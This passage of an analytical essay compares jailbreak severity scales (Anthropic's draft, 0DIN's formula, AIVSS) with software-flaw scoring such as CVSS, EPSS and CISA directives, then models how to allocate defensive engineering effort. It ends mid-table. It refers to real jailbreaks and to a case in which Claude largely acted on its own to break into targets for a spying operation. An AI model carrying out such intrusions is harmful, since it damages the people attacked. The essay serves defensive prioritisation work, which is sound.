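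The method works only if a point multiplies risk by the same amount on every factor, and the draft gives no evidence that it does. Two hypothetical jailbreaks illustrate the problem, assuming that all four factors run from 0 to 4. X is a secret technique that is awkward to use and works on few tasks, but it gives even experts help that could have severe consequences. Y is a public prompt that anyone can paste, but it helps only a little.

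| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 11 |
| Relative risk if every point multiplies risk by 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Relative risk if a point of gain multiplies it by 10 and any other point by 2 | 40,000 | 10,240 |

Y has the higher sum, so it ranks first. That ranking is correct if every point doubles the risk, which would make Y 32 times as dangerous as X. But if a point of capability gain multiplies risk by 10, X is about four times as dangerous as Y, and a team that ranked by the sum would fix the less dangerous jailbreak first.

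Whether X or Y ranks higher depends on how much each point of gain multiplies risk. X has three more points of gain than Y, but Y has eight more points on the other factors, which together multiply its risk by 256 (2^8). X is therefore more dangerous if each point of gain multiplies risk by more than about 6.3, since three points then multiply it by more than 256.

Nobody has measured this number for real jailbreaks, but 10 isn't unreasonably high. If a typical attack with a gain of 1 did $100,000 of extra damage and one with a gain of 4 did $100 million, each additional point would multiply the damage by 10 on average. Ease of weaponisation has less room to grow, because once half the people who have a technique can use it, making it easier can at most double the number who can.

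One fix is to give capability gain more weight. Multiplying by 10 is the same as doubling about 3.3 times, so each point of gain should count as 3.3 points. X would then score 15.3 and Y 13.3, which puts them in the right order. One way to set the weights would be to show experts many pairs like X and Y, ask which one in each pair they would rather see fixed, and find the weights that best match their answers.

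Even good weights would be approximate, because a point may matter more at one end of a factor's scale than at the other. For example, an attack with many steps may be nearly hopeless with a jailbreak that works on half the steps but quite feasible with one that works on nearly all of them. The last point of breadth could therefore add far more to severity than the first.

Multiplying the raw scores would be worse than adding them. X would get 4 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and drop off the list, even though its zero for discoverability means only that the technique is hard to obtain.

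Anthropic met a similar problem when ranking attackers. In an analysis of people who had misused its models, it counted how many techniques each had used from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 had used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers. But in that operation Claude worked largely by itself to break into targets around the world, and Anthropic's risk-scoring method gave the operation the maximum score of 100. A count gives every technique equal weight, just as a plain sum does with every point, so both can miss the one feature that makes a case dangerous.

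### Why the scoring stops at zero

Without the stop at zero capability gain, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high rating. If it was public, easy to use and worked on every task, it would score 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, one point more than Y. Adding the scores is most clearly wrong in this case, because no number of users can turn zero extra harm into a positive amount.

It also lets a one-point difference change the rating sharply. If an assessor gives the same jailbreak 1 for capability gain instead of 0, the sum is 13 out of a possible 16. Two careful assessors could easily differ by that one point, which moves the jailbreak from the bottom level to near the top of the range.

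Rounding can hide small gains that add up across many attackers. Suppose a jailbreak saves each attacker $50 worth of effort, and an assessor reasonably rates this as no gain. If 100,000 people use it, it saves them $5 million worth of effort in total.

Whether a jailbreak is rated zero also depends on the baseline. An assessor may find a gain when comparing a jailbroken model with ordinary security scanners, but none when comparing it with other companies' models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that may need common practices across the industry. The baseline can also change over time. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice, which would lower old ratings.

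Some ratings should go up later. Suppose a jailbreak gets CJS-0 because a rival company's model will do the same thing for anyone who asks. If the rival then repairs its safeguards, the jailbreak offers something attackers can't easily get elsewhere. But the assessor stopped at the first factor, so nobody has scored the other three, and nobody may remember to revisit the rating. Assessors could avoid this with little extra work by scoring all four factors every time and recording the date and the tools they compared against. They could still publish the level as CJS-0.

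### Why judgement can only raise a level

Anthropic treats the severity level given by the sum as a minimum. It gives three examples of reasons to assign a higher level: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak makes other unfixed jailbreaks materially worse.

A slow fix matters because harm accumulates until the jailbreak is fixed, even though the delay doesn't make the technique more dangerous on any one day. None of the four factors measures this accumulation. A jailbreak that causes $100,000 of harm a week does $200,000 of damage if the developer fixes it in two weeks, and $5 million if the fix takes 50 weeks.

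Judgement can also correct some of the errors that come from adding. X gives attackers expert help with severe consequences, so an assessor who noticed that the sum understated its risk could raise X to Y's level or above. The assessor couldn't lower Y's level, though, even if it was too high.

This is worth accepting because underrating a dangerous jailbreak usually does more harm than overrating a harmless one. The rule also stops a company that rates jailbreaks of its own model, and so has an interest in low ratings, from arguing a level down after adding up the scores.

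The drawback is that assessors can't correct ratings that are too high. Suppose a team rates 100 jailbreaks, of which 10 deserve to be high. The sum gives a high rating to eight of those 10 and to eight others that don't deserve it. Assessors can raise the two that were missed, but they can't lower the eight that were overrated. The team then has 18 urgent jailbreaks instead of 10, and nearly half of its urgent work goes to the wrong ones. If this continues, people may stop treating a high rating as urgent.

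The rule also does little against an assessor who wants a low rating from the start, because they don't need to lower the final level. They can score the capability gain as 0, which produces CJS-0 whatever the other factors are. An outsider checking a company's ratings should therefore look first at the capability gains it scored as 0.

The floor applies only within a single assessment, so a later assessment can produce a lower level, as it does for Log4Shell. A company could reassess jailbreaks to replace ratings that new tools have made outdated, but it could also abuse the process by reassessing only the jailbreaks it wants rated lower. A fixed schedule for reassessment would make this abuse harder.

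### 0DIN's score from 0 to 10

Mozilla's 0DIN project had a numerical scale before Anthropic published its draft. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* explains that CVSS gave security researchers a common language for deciding which software flaws to fix first, and that 0DIN wanted the same for jailbreaks. 0DIN calculates its score as

10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and M is the share of tested models. R is the share of test subjects to which a researcher can redirect it, and F is the average quality of the harmful answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, V is 0.6, M is 0.7, R is two-thirds and F is 0.8, so the score is

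10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

Unlike Anthropic's draft, this formula has explicit weights, so anyone can see what 0DIN considers important and dispute it. Breadth, in its various meanings, accounts for 70% of the score. Answer quality accounts for the other 30%, but it is only part of capability gain, because even a perfect answer may be available in a library. The formula has no baseline for what attackers could already find without the jailbreak, so finding the Log4Shell vulnerability would score as high today as it would have in 2021, before the vulnerability was public. The formula also leaves out how easy the technique is to use and obtain.

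Two extreme cases show the effect of the weights. A jailbreak that gets every model from every company to respond on every subject, but only with worthless answers, scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3) = 7.0, slightly more than 0DIN's worked example. 0DIN's bounty programme would reject it, because answers must score at least 70% on its standard tests, but the formula has no such minimum. A jailbreak that gets flawless answers on the most dangerous subject, but works on no other subject and on only one model out of 31, from one company out of five, scores about 3.5, although a government worried about that subject would rank it above the first.

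The emphasis on breadth makes sense for 0DIN because 0DIN needs to compare techniques that outside researchers send in. If a technique works on five companies' models, all five have something to fix. The score is much less suited to a single developer that wants to know which jailbreak of its own model could do the most harm.

The score also depends on the list of subjects. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that a year of submissions exposed gaps in the original four tests, because attackers were redirecting the same technique from one kind of harm to another. 0DIN now has seven tests. If a jailbreak works on only two subjects, expanding the list from four to seven lowers R from 0.5 to 0.29 and the score by about 0.6, even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed. Scores from before and after such a revision are therefore not comparable unless someone recalculates the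 old ones.

### AIVSS and the weaknesses of agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software security risks, is developing a broader scale called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to Resilient Cyber, AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and focuses first on risks from AI agents. It also covers problems that aren't jailbreaks, such as poisoned training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals. Like CVSS, it combines measures of severity and exploitability into a number, and it comes with an online calculator.

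An airline comparing a jailbreak of its maintenance agent with the agent's other faults would find this more useful than CJS, which rates only jailbreaks. A government that wants to know whether a jailbreak gives hackers a new ability would probably learn more from CJS, because CJS assesses capability gain first.

Resilient Cyber also reports that AIVSS has incorporated a decision-tree method from software security. In a decision tree, each answer determines what the assessor considers next, and the last answer leads to a decision, so one set of weights doesn't have to fit every case. For example, an assessor might first ask whether the output could cause mass casualties, and consider discoverability only if the answer was no. The stop at zero in CJS already works like the first branch of a tree, and the other branch leads to a sum. But a tree with many questions soon has too many branches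 for anyone to check. Four questions with five possible answers each produce 625 paths.

Resilient Cyber recommends AIVSS as the natural place for a common standard, but its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation isn't neutral. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST, so the two efforts could conceivably merge.

### Would two assessors give the same rating?

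A severity scale is of little use if the rating depends mainly on who assigns it. Anthropic's draft doesn't report a trial in which several people rated the same jailbreaks independently, so it is unclear how closely raters would agree.

Small disagreements on individual factors can add up to a large difference in the sum. Suppose two assessors each score a factor correctly half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time, and one point too low a quarter of the time. If all their errors are independent, their sums will match for only about 20% of jailbreaks and differ by three points or more for another 21%. If each point doubles the risk, a three-point difference is an eightfold difference in risk. Grouping the sums into five levels would hide many of these disagreements, but it would make those near a boundary more important.

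The dispute over Fable 5 is the best evidence of how much real assessments can differ. The US government considered the reported jailbreak serious enough for export controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, called the same behaviour "the model working as intended" for defensive work (*Atlantic*, quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic had given her the government's report and asked for her opinion, though she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations.

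If those tests were right, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. The whole disagreement would then have been about the first factor, and the two sides could have settled it by running other models on the same task. That counts in the scale's favour. However, Anthropic published the draft after the dispute, and the draft's first rule supports the company's side. The case of zero extra harm shows that the rule has a sound justification of its own, but it would be more convincing if people with no stake in the outcome had tried it on a range of jailbreaks.

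Less famous cases also produce disagreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the findings are. Without agreed criteria, it is hard to tell whether the two sides disagree about the facts, such as how often a technique works, or about how much those facts matter.

Software can make scoring more consistent. 0DIN's standard tests check answers automatically for particular content, so two people who submit the same answers should get the same result. Automatic graders can also match human judgements of whether an answer is complete, as Chu and colleagues found with JADES. But these tools measure the part of severity that is easiest to define. No program can determine from an answer what the attacker could have got elsewhere or how many other people know the technique. Those are the judgements experts disagreed on in the case of Fable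 5.

A proper trial of CJS would be cheap. A dozen assessors from companies, governments and universities could independently rate the same 30 jailbreaks. If their disagreements were mostly about one factor, its description would need more work. The trial could also show whether companies consistently give their own models lower scores than outsiders do, which would be worth knowing before anyone attached legal consequences to a severity level.

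### Why a rough scale may still be worth having

Developers already have to rank jailbreaks, whether or not they have a formula. Anthropic expects a shared standard to help developers sort new findings, launch capable models more safely, and describe risks consistently to governments and partners. Consistency matters more as companies exchange more information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025 to share details of weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. If one company warns another of a "serious" jailbreak, the second has to guess what the word means. It would learn much more from a score of 4 for capability gain and 1 for breadth, even if the two companies would combine those numbers differently.

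According to Resilient Cyber, the worst outcome is for every company and regulator to have its own scale, leaving users to translate between them. A common scale avoids this even if its weights are imperfect, and people can correct the weights later if they have kept the separate scores and not just the final level. A rating should therefore always come with the scores behind it.

Imperfect weights also cause fewer ranking errors than the example of X and Y might suggest. If one jailbreak scores at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on one, it ranks higher under any positive weights, so the choice of weights matters only when each jailbreak scores higher on at least one factor. Suppose that a point of capability gain multiplies risk by 10 and a point on any other factor multiplies it by 2, and that we compare every pair of possible score sets, leaving out those with zero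 gain. The plain sum orders 76% of pairs correctly and 14% incorrectly, and ties the remaining 10%. Real jailbreaks won't be spread evenly over the possible scores, so the true figures would differ, but a sum with badly wrong weights would still be much better than choosing at random.

In each of the 14% of pairs that it misranks, the sum places the jailbreak with the greater capability gain too low because that jailbreak is narrower, harder to use or harder to find. A team can guard against this without waiting for better weights by having an expert review every jailbreak that scores 3 or 4 for capability gain, whatever its sum.

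## What do two decades of rating software flaws teach about rating jailbreaks?

Anthropic modelled its draft scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used since 2005 to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government used CVSS to set repair deadlines for its agencies. It switched to a different method in 2026, after experience had shown that attackers often ignore the flaws with the highest scores. Anyone who wants to attach deadlines to jailbreak ratings can learn from that experience, although differences between software and AI models limit the comparison.

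### What CVSS measures

A CVSS base score combines two subscores. Exploitability covers how an attacker would reach the flaw, how complicated the attack is, and whether the attacker needs an account on the system. Impact covers how far an attack would expose data, let the attacker alter it, or put the system out of action. In version 2 of CVSS, each subscore ran from 0 to 10, and the base score was

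1.176 × (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5)

A flaw with no impact scored 0 whatever its exploitability, much as a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest CJS level.

The base score formula does not account for whether anyone has attacked the flaw, so the score stays the same when someone publishes a working attack. CVSS has further metrics for current threats and for the importance of the affected system, but Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, point out that NIST distributes only base scores on a large scale.

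Governments still found CVSS attractive because it supplied a number for almost every known flaw. In 2015, the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems that anyone could reach over the internet. *BOD 19-02*, a binding operational directive for civilian agencies from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, shortened this to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for flaws rated "high". CISA later conceded on the directive's page that the base score alone isn't enough to set priorities.

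### Do attackers use the flaws with the highest scores?

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Jacobs and colleagues found recorded attempts to exploit 6.4% of the 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022. CISA's *BOD 22-01* puts the share below 4%. Few of these attacks are widespread. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organisations. Companies typically fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month, so it matters a great deal which ones they pick.

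Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested whether CVSS scores predict which flaws attackers exploit. They borrowed the case-control method that doctors had used to link smoking to lung cancer. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. For comparison, they repeatedly drew random samples, matched to the cases by impact, from the national database of 49,599 flaws and counted how many flaws in each sample attackers had exploited.

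In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 48 of the 960 flaws that scored 6 or more (5%), and 4 of the 289 that scored less (1.4%). If a team had fixed only the higher-scoring flaws, 5% of its fixes would have been for exploited flaws, compared with 4.2% if it had picked from the whole sample at random. In the published version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high score is equivalent to picking flaws at random.

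That conclusion is a little too harsh. Impact makes up much of the CVSS score, so matching the samples by impact removed much of the score's information. The exploitability subscore could add little, because it was between 8 and 10 for almost every flaw and a two-point difference changes the base score by less than one point. In the unmatched data, attackers had exploited about 8.7% of the flaws that scored 9 or more, and 1.3% of those below 6. The score therefore carries some information, but more than 90% of the top-scoring flaws had no recorded exploitation, and about half of the exploited flaws scored below 9.

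A flaw's presence in attack kits sold on the black market was a better sign that attackers were using it. Allodi and Massacci also collected 114 flaws from such kits, and Symantec had seen about three-quarters of them in real attacks.

### Predicting the next 30 days

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers work through FIRST, an international association of security teams. The third version used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, its maker, its CVSS metrics and whether anyone had published code to attack it. A machine-learning model compared these with 6.4 million observations of attacks. The scores change daily as new information arrives.

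Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data through October 2022 and tested it on attacks that December. They measured coverage, the share of attacked flaws that a strategy would have fixed, and efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that attackers later targeted.

| Strategy | Share of all flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
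| EPSS, with the same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| EPSS, with the same coverage | 7.3% | About 82% | About 47% |

With EPSS, defenders could get the same coverage by fixing just under 14,000 flaws instead of 110,000. CVSS was still better than choosing flaws at random, since fixing a random 15% would cover only about 15% of those attacked. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a June 2026 release that improved on the previous version by 23%.

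EPSS has two limits that matter for jailbreaks. It is trained mainly on data from devices that detect known attacks on public networks, so it may miss a careful attack on a single target. It also predicts only whether an attack will happen, without estimating its impact or accounting for an organisation's own defences (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). A flaw with a 1% chance of being used for a harmless prank therefore gets the same score as one with a 1% chance of being used to cause a blackout at a hospital.

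### The catalogue of known exploited flaws

In 2021, CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers had already used. A flaw goes on the list if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear fix. Under BOD 22-01, agencies normally had two weeks to fix each newly listed flaw. By CISA's figures, attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, so a 30-day deadline would come too late for most of them.

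When Jacobs and colleagues tested CISA's catalogue against a month of attacks, its efficiency was high, at 53.2%, but its coverage was only 5.9%. Coverage was low partly because they counted any recorded attempt, even against a computer that didn't have the flaw, while CISA wanted firm evidence of real exploitation. Even a complete catalogue couldn't warn anyone about the first attack on a flaw.

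### Putting likelihood and damage in a grid

Since CVSS barely measures likelihood and EPSS doesn't measure damage, a team might want to combine the two. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of damage on the other. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and can even do worse than choosing at random.

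Suppose a grid rates hazards by likelihood and damage, each of which is either low or high. A likelihood above 50% a year counts as high, and so does damage above $500,000. A hazard is rated "low" if both are low, "medium" if only one is high, and "high" if both are high.

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Damage | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
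| B | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

A team that followed the grid would deal with B and C first, although A has more than twice the expected loss of either. The grid puts a 40% chance in the same category as a 1% chance, and it rates B and C higher because each crosses one category boundary. Such errors are most common when more severe hazards tend to be less likely. Jailbreaks may well follow that pattern, because developers fix public techniques quickly and guard the most dangerous subjects best.

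More bands would reduce the errors without removing them. A team that has actual probabilities and damage estimates should multiply them instead of using the grid.

### A decision tree and the 2026 directive

CERT/CC, a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and published an alternative the next year. The alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is a decision tree that leads to an action, such as fixing a flaw at once or leaving it until the next upgrade. Organisations can use different trees, because a software maker and a hospital have different decisions to make.

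CISA adopted this approach for federal agencies on 10 June 2026. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers. "Check" in this table means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

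| Exposed? | Automatable? | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and check |

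Suppose an agency has the same flaw on its public website and on an internal server. Attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but nobody has exploited the flaw yet. The agency has 3 days to fix the website and 60 days to fix the server. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalogue, the agency has 3 days to fix both and must check both for intruders. The CVSS base score would be the same for both systems, before and after CISA added the flaw.

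CISA says it is acting now because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. The policy also allows less urgent fixes to wait. Digital Today's *US government cuts deadline to 3 days for top AI-era cyber flaws* reports that CISA estimates only 1% of flaws need fixing within 3 days.

The tree also sorts flaws into categories, so Cox's criticism applies to it. It doesn't account for what a system is for, so it doesn't distinguish total control of a test machine from total control of a payroll system. Practitioners quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* welcomed the directive's aim, but one doubted that anyone would make agencies assess risk properly after deep cuts at CISA. It's too early to say whether the directive has reduced break-ins.

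### Who installs the fix?

When a software maker releases a fix, every customer still has to install it. CISA's deadlines are for those customers, many of whom are slow to install fixes. Digital Today cites a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, and took a median of 43 days.

A company that runs its own AI model doesn't have this problem, because when it changes the safeguards on its own computers, every user gets the new version at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while a software maker usually can't switch off copies on other people's machines. The delay in fixing a hosted model comes almost entirely from the developer's work, so a deadline has to apply to the developer.

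The comparison with software is too optimistic for downloadable models. A company installs a software fix because it is the likely victim of an attack, but someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the unprotected version.

### When a fix covers only part of the problem

A software fix usually changes the faulty code, and engineers can rerun the attack to check that it no longer works. Such fixes sometimes fail, but engineers have a definite fault to look for, whereas a jailbreak may have no single fault behind it. The developer trains a classifier on examples of the technique and hopes that it will recognise variations.

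Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported Fable 5 technique in over 99% of cases, and Resilient Cyber notes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, verified this. A 1% failure rate would be unusual and alarming in a software fix. The 99% figure also covers only the technique Anthropic had been told about. A jailbreak therefore needs retesting with new variations after a fix, and its rating should fall only as far as the results justify.

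It's also harder to say when two jailbreaks are the same than when two software flaws are. Each known software flaw has an identifier, which lets EPSS and CISA's catalogue match it to attacks. If someone rewords a jailbreak and translates it into another language, assessors might count one technique or three. A catalogue of jailbreaks would have to group them by method, and experts could disagree about the groups.

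Some jailbreak techniques work on several companies' models, much as Log4Shell affected every program that contained Log4j. Log4j's maintainers could fix their code once for everyone to copy, but each AI company has to build its own fix. How companies warn each other therefore matters more for these jailbreaks than for most software flaws.

### The missing record of attacks

The hardest part of the software system to copy is its data. Security companies run hundreds of thousands of sensors that record attacks on other people's networks, and several companies share the results with the developers of EPSS. But jailbreak attempts happen in private conversations that normally only the model's developer can examine, and if the attacker runs a downloaded model, there may be no one else who can see them.

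Developers publish some cases of misuse, but they choose which ones and can report only what they have detected. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of known jailbreaks have been used to cause harm. Borrowing the 4% to 6% figure for software flaws would be a mistake, because criminals' reasons for choosing a software flaw may not apply to a jailbreak. Companies could build a shared record by reporting, for each technique, how many accounts had tried it and what their users were trying to do, without publishing the conversations. With enough reports, researchers could test whether public discussion of a technique or the existence of an automated tool for it predicts misuse.

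Even good data wouldn't help much with rating the worst jailbreaks. EPSS can be trained on thousands of exploited flaws, but there is no comparable set of biological attacks made with jailbroken models, and defenders shouldn't wait for one before setting priorities.

### Adapting the method to jailbreaks

Evidence of misuse should still count, and the safest way to use it is to let it raise a jailbreak's priority but never lower it. BOD 26-04 already works this way. Adding a flaw to the catalogue never gives an agency more time to fix it, and a flaw that nobody has exploited can still have a 3-day deadline if it is dangerous enough on the other three questions. A developer that finds criminals using a narrow jailbreak for fraud should move it up the list, but shouldn't move a jailbreak for pathogens down just because nobody has used it.

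Jailbreak ratings could also easily copy the practice of ending with an action, which avoids some arguments about scores. Two assessors may disagree about whether a jailbreak deserves a 2 or a 3 for breadth, but they don't need to settle the disagreement if both scores lead to the same repair. The possible actions for a hosted model include suspending it, blocking the technique immediately with a crude filter, training a more precise classifier, and recording the technique for the next routine update. To choose among these, assessors would need to weigh the harm from the jailbreak against the loss to ordinary users, because a crude filter, unlike most software fixes, also blocks harmless requests.

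The search for earlier break-ins may be even more useful for AI than for software. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance recommends that agencies collect evidence within a day and produce a report within three days. A developer that keeps records of conversations could search them to learn whether anyone had used a jailbreak before it was reported. That would give the developer evidence of misuse that outsiders lack, and might identify people who already have dangerous answers, which a later fix can't take back.

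Organisations are most likely to neglect context. CVSS has long let them adjust a score for their own systems, but Resilient Cyber observes that most never do. CISA made this easier by publishing the answers to three of its four questions, so an agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed. An AI developer could likewise publish what a technique does and how easily it works, and leave each business customer to work out what the model could reach or change if someone used the technique on the customer's system. An airline could do that for its maintenance agent in an afternoon, and limit the agent's access before the developer had finished its fix.

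## How should a limited defence be divided among exposures?

Even an accurate severity ranking isn't a spending plan. It puts exposures in order of the harm they could cause, but a defender also needs to know how much of that harm another engineer would prevent. The quantity to compare is

harm averted per unit spent = fall in expected harm ÷ cost of the work

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists four considerations for choosing a response to a jailbreak, covering both parts of this fraction. The two about harm are whether the jailbreak is public and how broad and accurate its answers are. The two about the burden of a fix are the resources it would take and its effect on legitimate users.

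### Ten engineers and three exposures

Suppose a developer has ten engineers for the coming year and three exposures to reduce. A is a rare catastrophe, B is a narrow kind of cyber misuse, and C is a common but minor harm. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Exposure | Expected loss | First five engineers avert | Next five avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
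| C | 4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

A developer that put all ten engineers on the worst exposure would avert $5.0 million in losses. Splitting them evenly between A and C would avert $7.6 million, even though C has the smallest expected loss of the three. An even split between A and B would avert $7.0 million, and one between B and C would avert $6.6 million.

The best split assigns each group of five to the exposure where it averts the most. The first group goes to A (4.0) and the second to C (3.6). If the developer hired five more, they would go to B (3.0).

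This method works as long as each group averts less than the previous one on the same exposure. It can fail when work averts harm only once it is complete. Suppose two unrelated jailbreaks both lead to A, and fixing each takes five engineers. The first five might avert nothing, because attackers would use the other jailbreak, while all ten might avert $9.0 million. A developer that assigned one group at a time would never start on A, even though assigning everyone to A would be the best plan.

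Diminishing returns seem common in practice. In one of Anthropic's tests, retraining a classifier on machine-written variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. Further work on the same attacks could have lowered the rate by at most another 0.53 percentage points. But attackers can make more defensive work worthwhile again by inventing new methods, and Anthropic expects some future ones to get around these defences entirely.

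### If attackers switch, or the estimate is wrong

The figure of 4.0 for A assumes that attackers who fail there give up. Suppose instead that half of them switch to another route, such as a rival's model, and do as much harm that way. The first five engineers on A then avert only $2.0 million, and the best plan is B with C. In general,

harm averted = harm blocked × (1 − share who switch × relative harm of the new route)

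If half the attackers switch but do only 40% as much harm by the new route, the first five engineers on A avert $4.0 million × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = $3.2 million. A with C is then the best plan again.

Now suppose that nobody switches, but A is ten times as likely as the developer thought, so every figure for A rises tenfold. Putting ten engineers on A averts $50 million, while splitting them between A and C averts $43.6 million, so all ten should work on A.

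The original split is best if A's true likelihood is between 0.75 and 3.6 times the developer's estimate. Below that range, B should replace A, and above it, A should get everyone. A developer might be able to estimate the likelihood of ordinary fraud that accurately, because fraud has a long record. Of the numbers in the plan, though, it knows least about the likelihood of a biological attack using a jailbroken model, and that estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of four.

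This makes better estimates valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is ten times likelier than estimated, and a 90% chance that it is no threat at all. On average, A is as likely as the original estimate, so a developer that can't find out more should still choose A with C, which averts $7.6 million on average. If it could learn the truth first, it would put everyone on A in the first case and choose B with C in the second, averting

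0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 6.6 = $10.9 million

The knowledge is worth about $3.3 million, more than the losses five engineers would avert on B. Real research would resolve less of the uncertainty, but it could still be a better use of some staff than another round of fixes.

### Rare catastrophes or frequent harms?

People who want to put rare catastrophes first point to their size. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion. If a model raised the yearly chance of an event that large by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about $1.4 billion a year.

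Anthropic also argues that biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks and may come without early warning. A developer can learn from the first hundred frauds and prevent many of the next thousand, but it can't use that method on pandemics. For similar reasons, Anthropic gives pandemic threats priority over chemical ones. It expects a chemical campaign to need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give authorities chances to detect it.

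The case for prioritising frequent harms is that they have victims now, and that a developer can measure whether its safeguards help. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that AI helps cyberattackers at many stages of an attack, letting them work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources. Small losses also add up. For example, two million frauds of $500 each would cost $1 billion.

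Estimates for catastrophes lack a comparable record. Anthropic's 2025 report acknowledges that nobody can estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons from solid real-world statistics, and its 2026 report notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have so far been rare and caused limited casualties. If the true increase in risk were one in 10 million, the expected loss would fall from $1.4 billion to $1.4 million. A developer could justify almost any budget by guessing the probability of any disaster it can imagine.

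Both sides can agree to set priorities by expected harm and still disagree about how far to trust a guess about likelihood. The case for assigning engineers to a rare catastrophe is much stronger for the first few than for the last. In the example, the first five belong on A even if the developer has overestimated its likelihood by a quarter. The next five belong there only if the developer has underestimated it by a factor of 3.6 or more. A developer should therefore readily give a potential catastrophe some protection, but ask for better evidence before committing the whole defence to it.

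### When the attacker picks the weakest route

The share of attackers who switch depends on where the defender puts its safeguards. Game theorists study this as a security game, in which the defender commits to a plan first and the attacker observes it, then chooses the route with the highest expected gain. Police at Los Angeles airport began using such a model in 2007 to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

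Suppose an attacker can do $12 million of damage by route 1 or $8 million by route 2. Without a defence, either attack is certain to succeed. The defender has ten engineers, and each can lower the chance of success on one route by ten percentage points.

| Engineers on route 1 | Engineers on route 2 | Expected damage, route 1 | Expected damage, route 2 | Damage after the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
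| 10 | 0 | $0 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 8 | 2 | $2.4 million | $6.4 million | $6.4 million |
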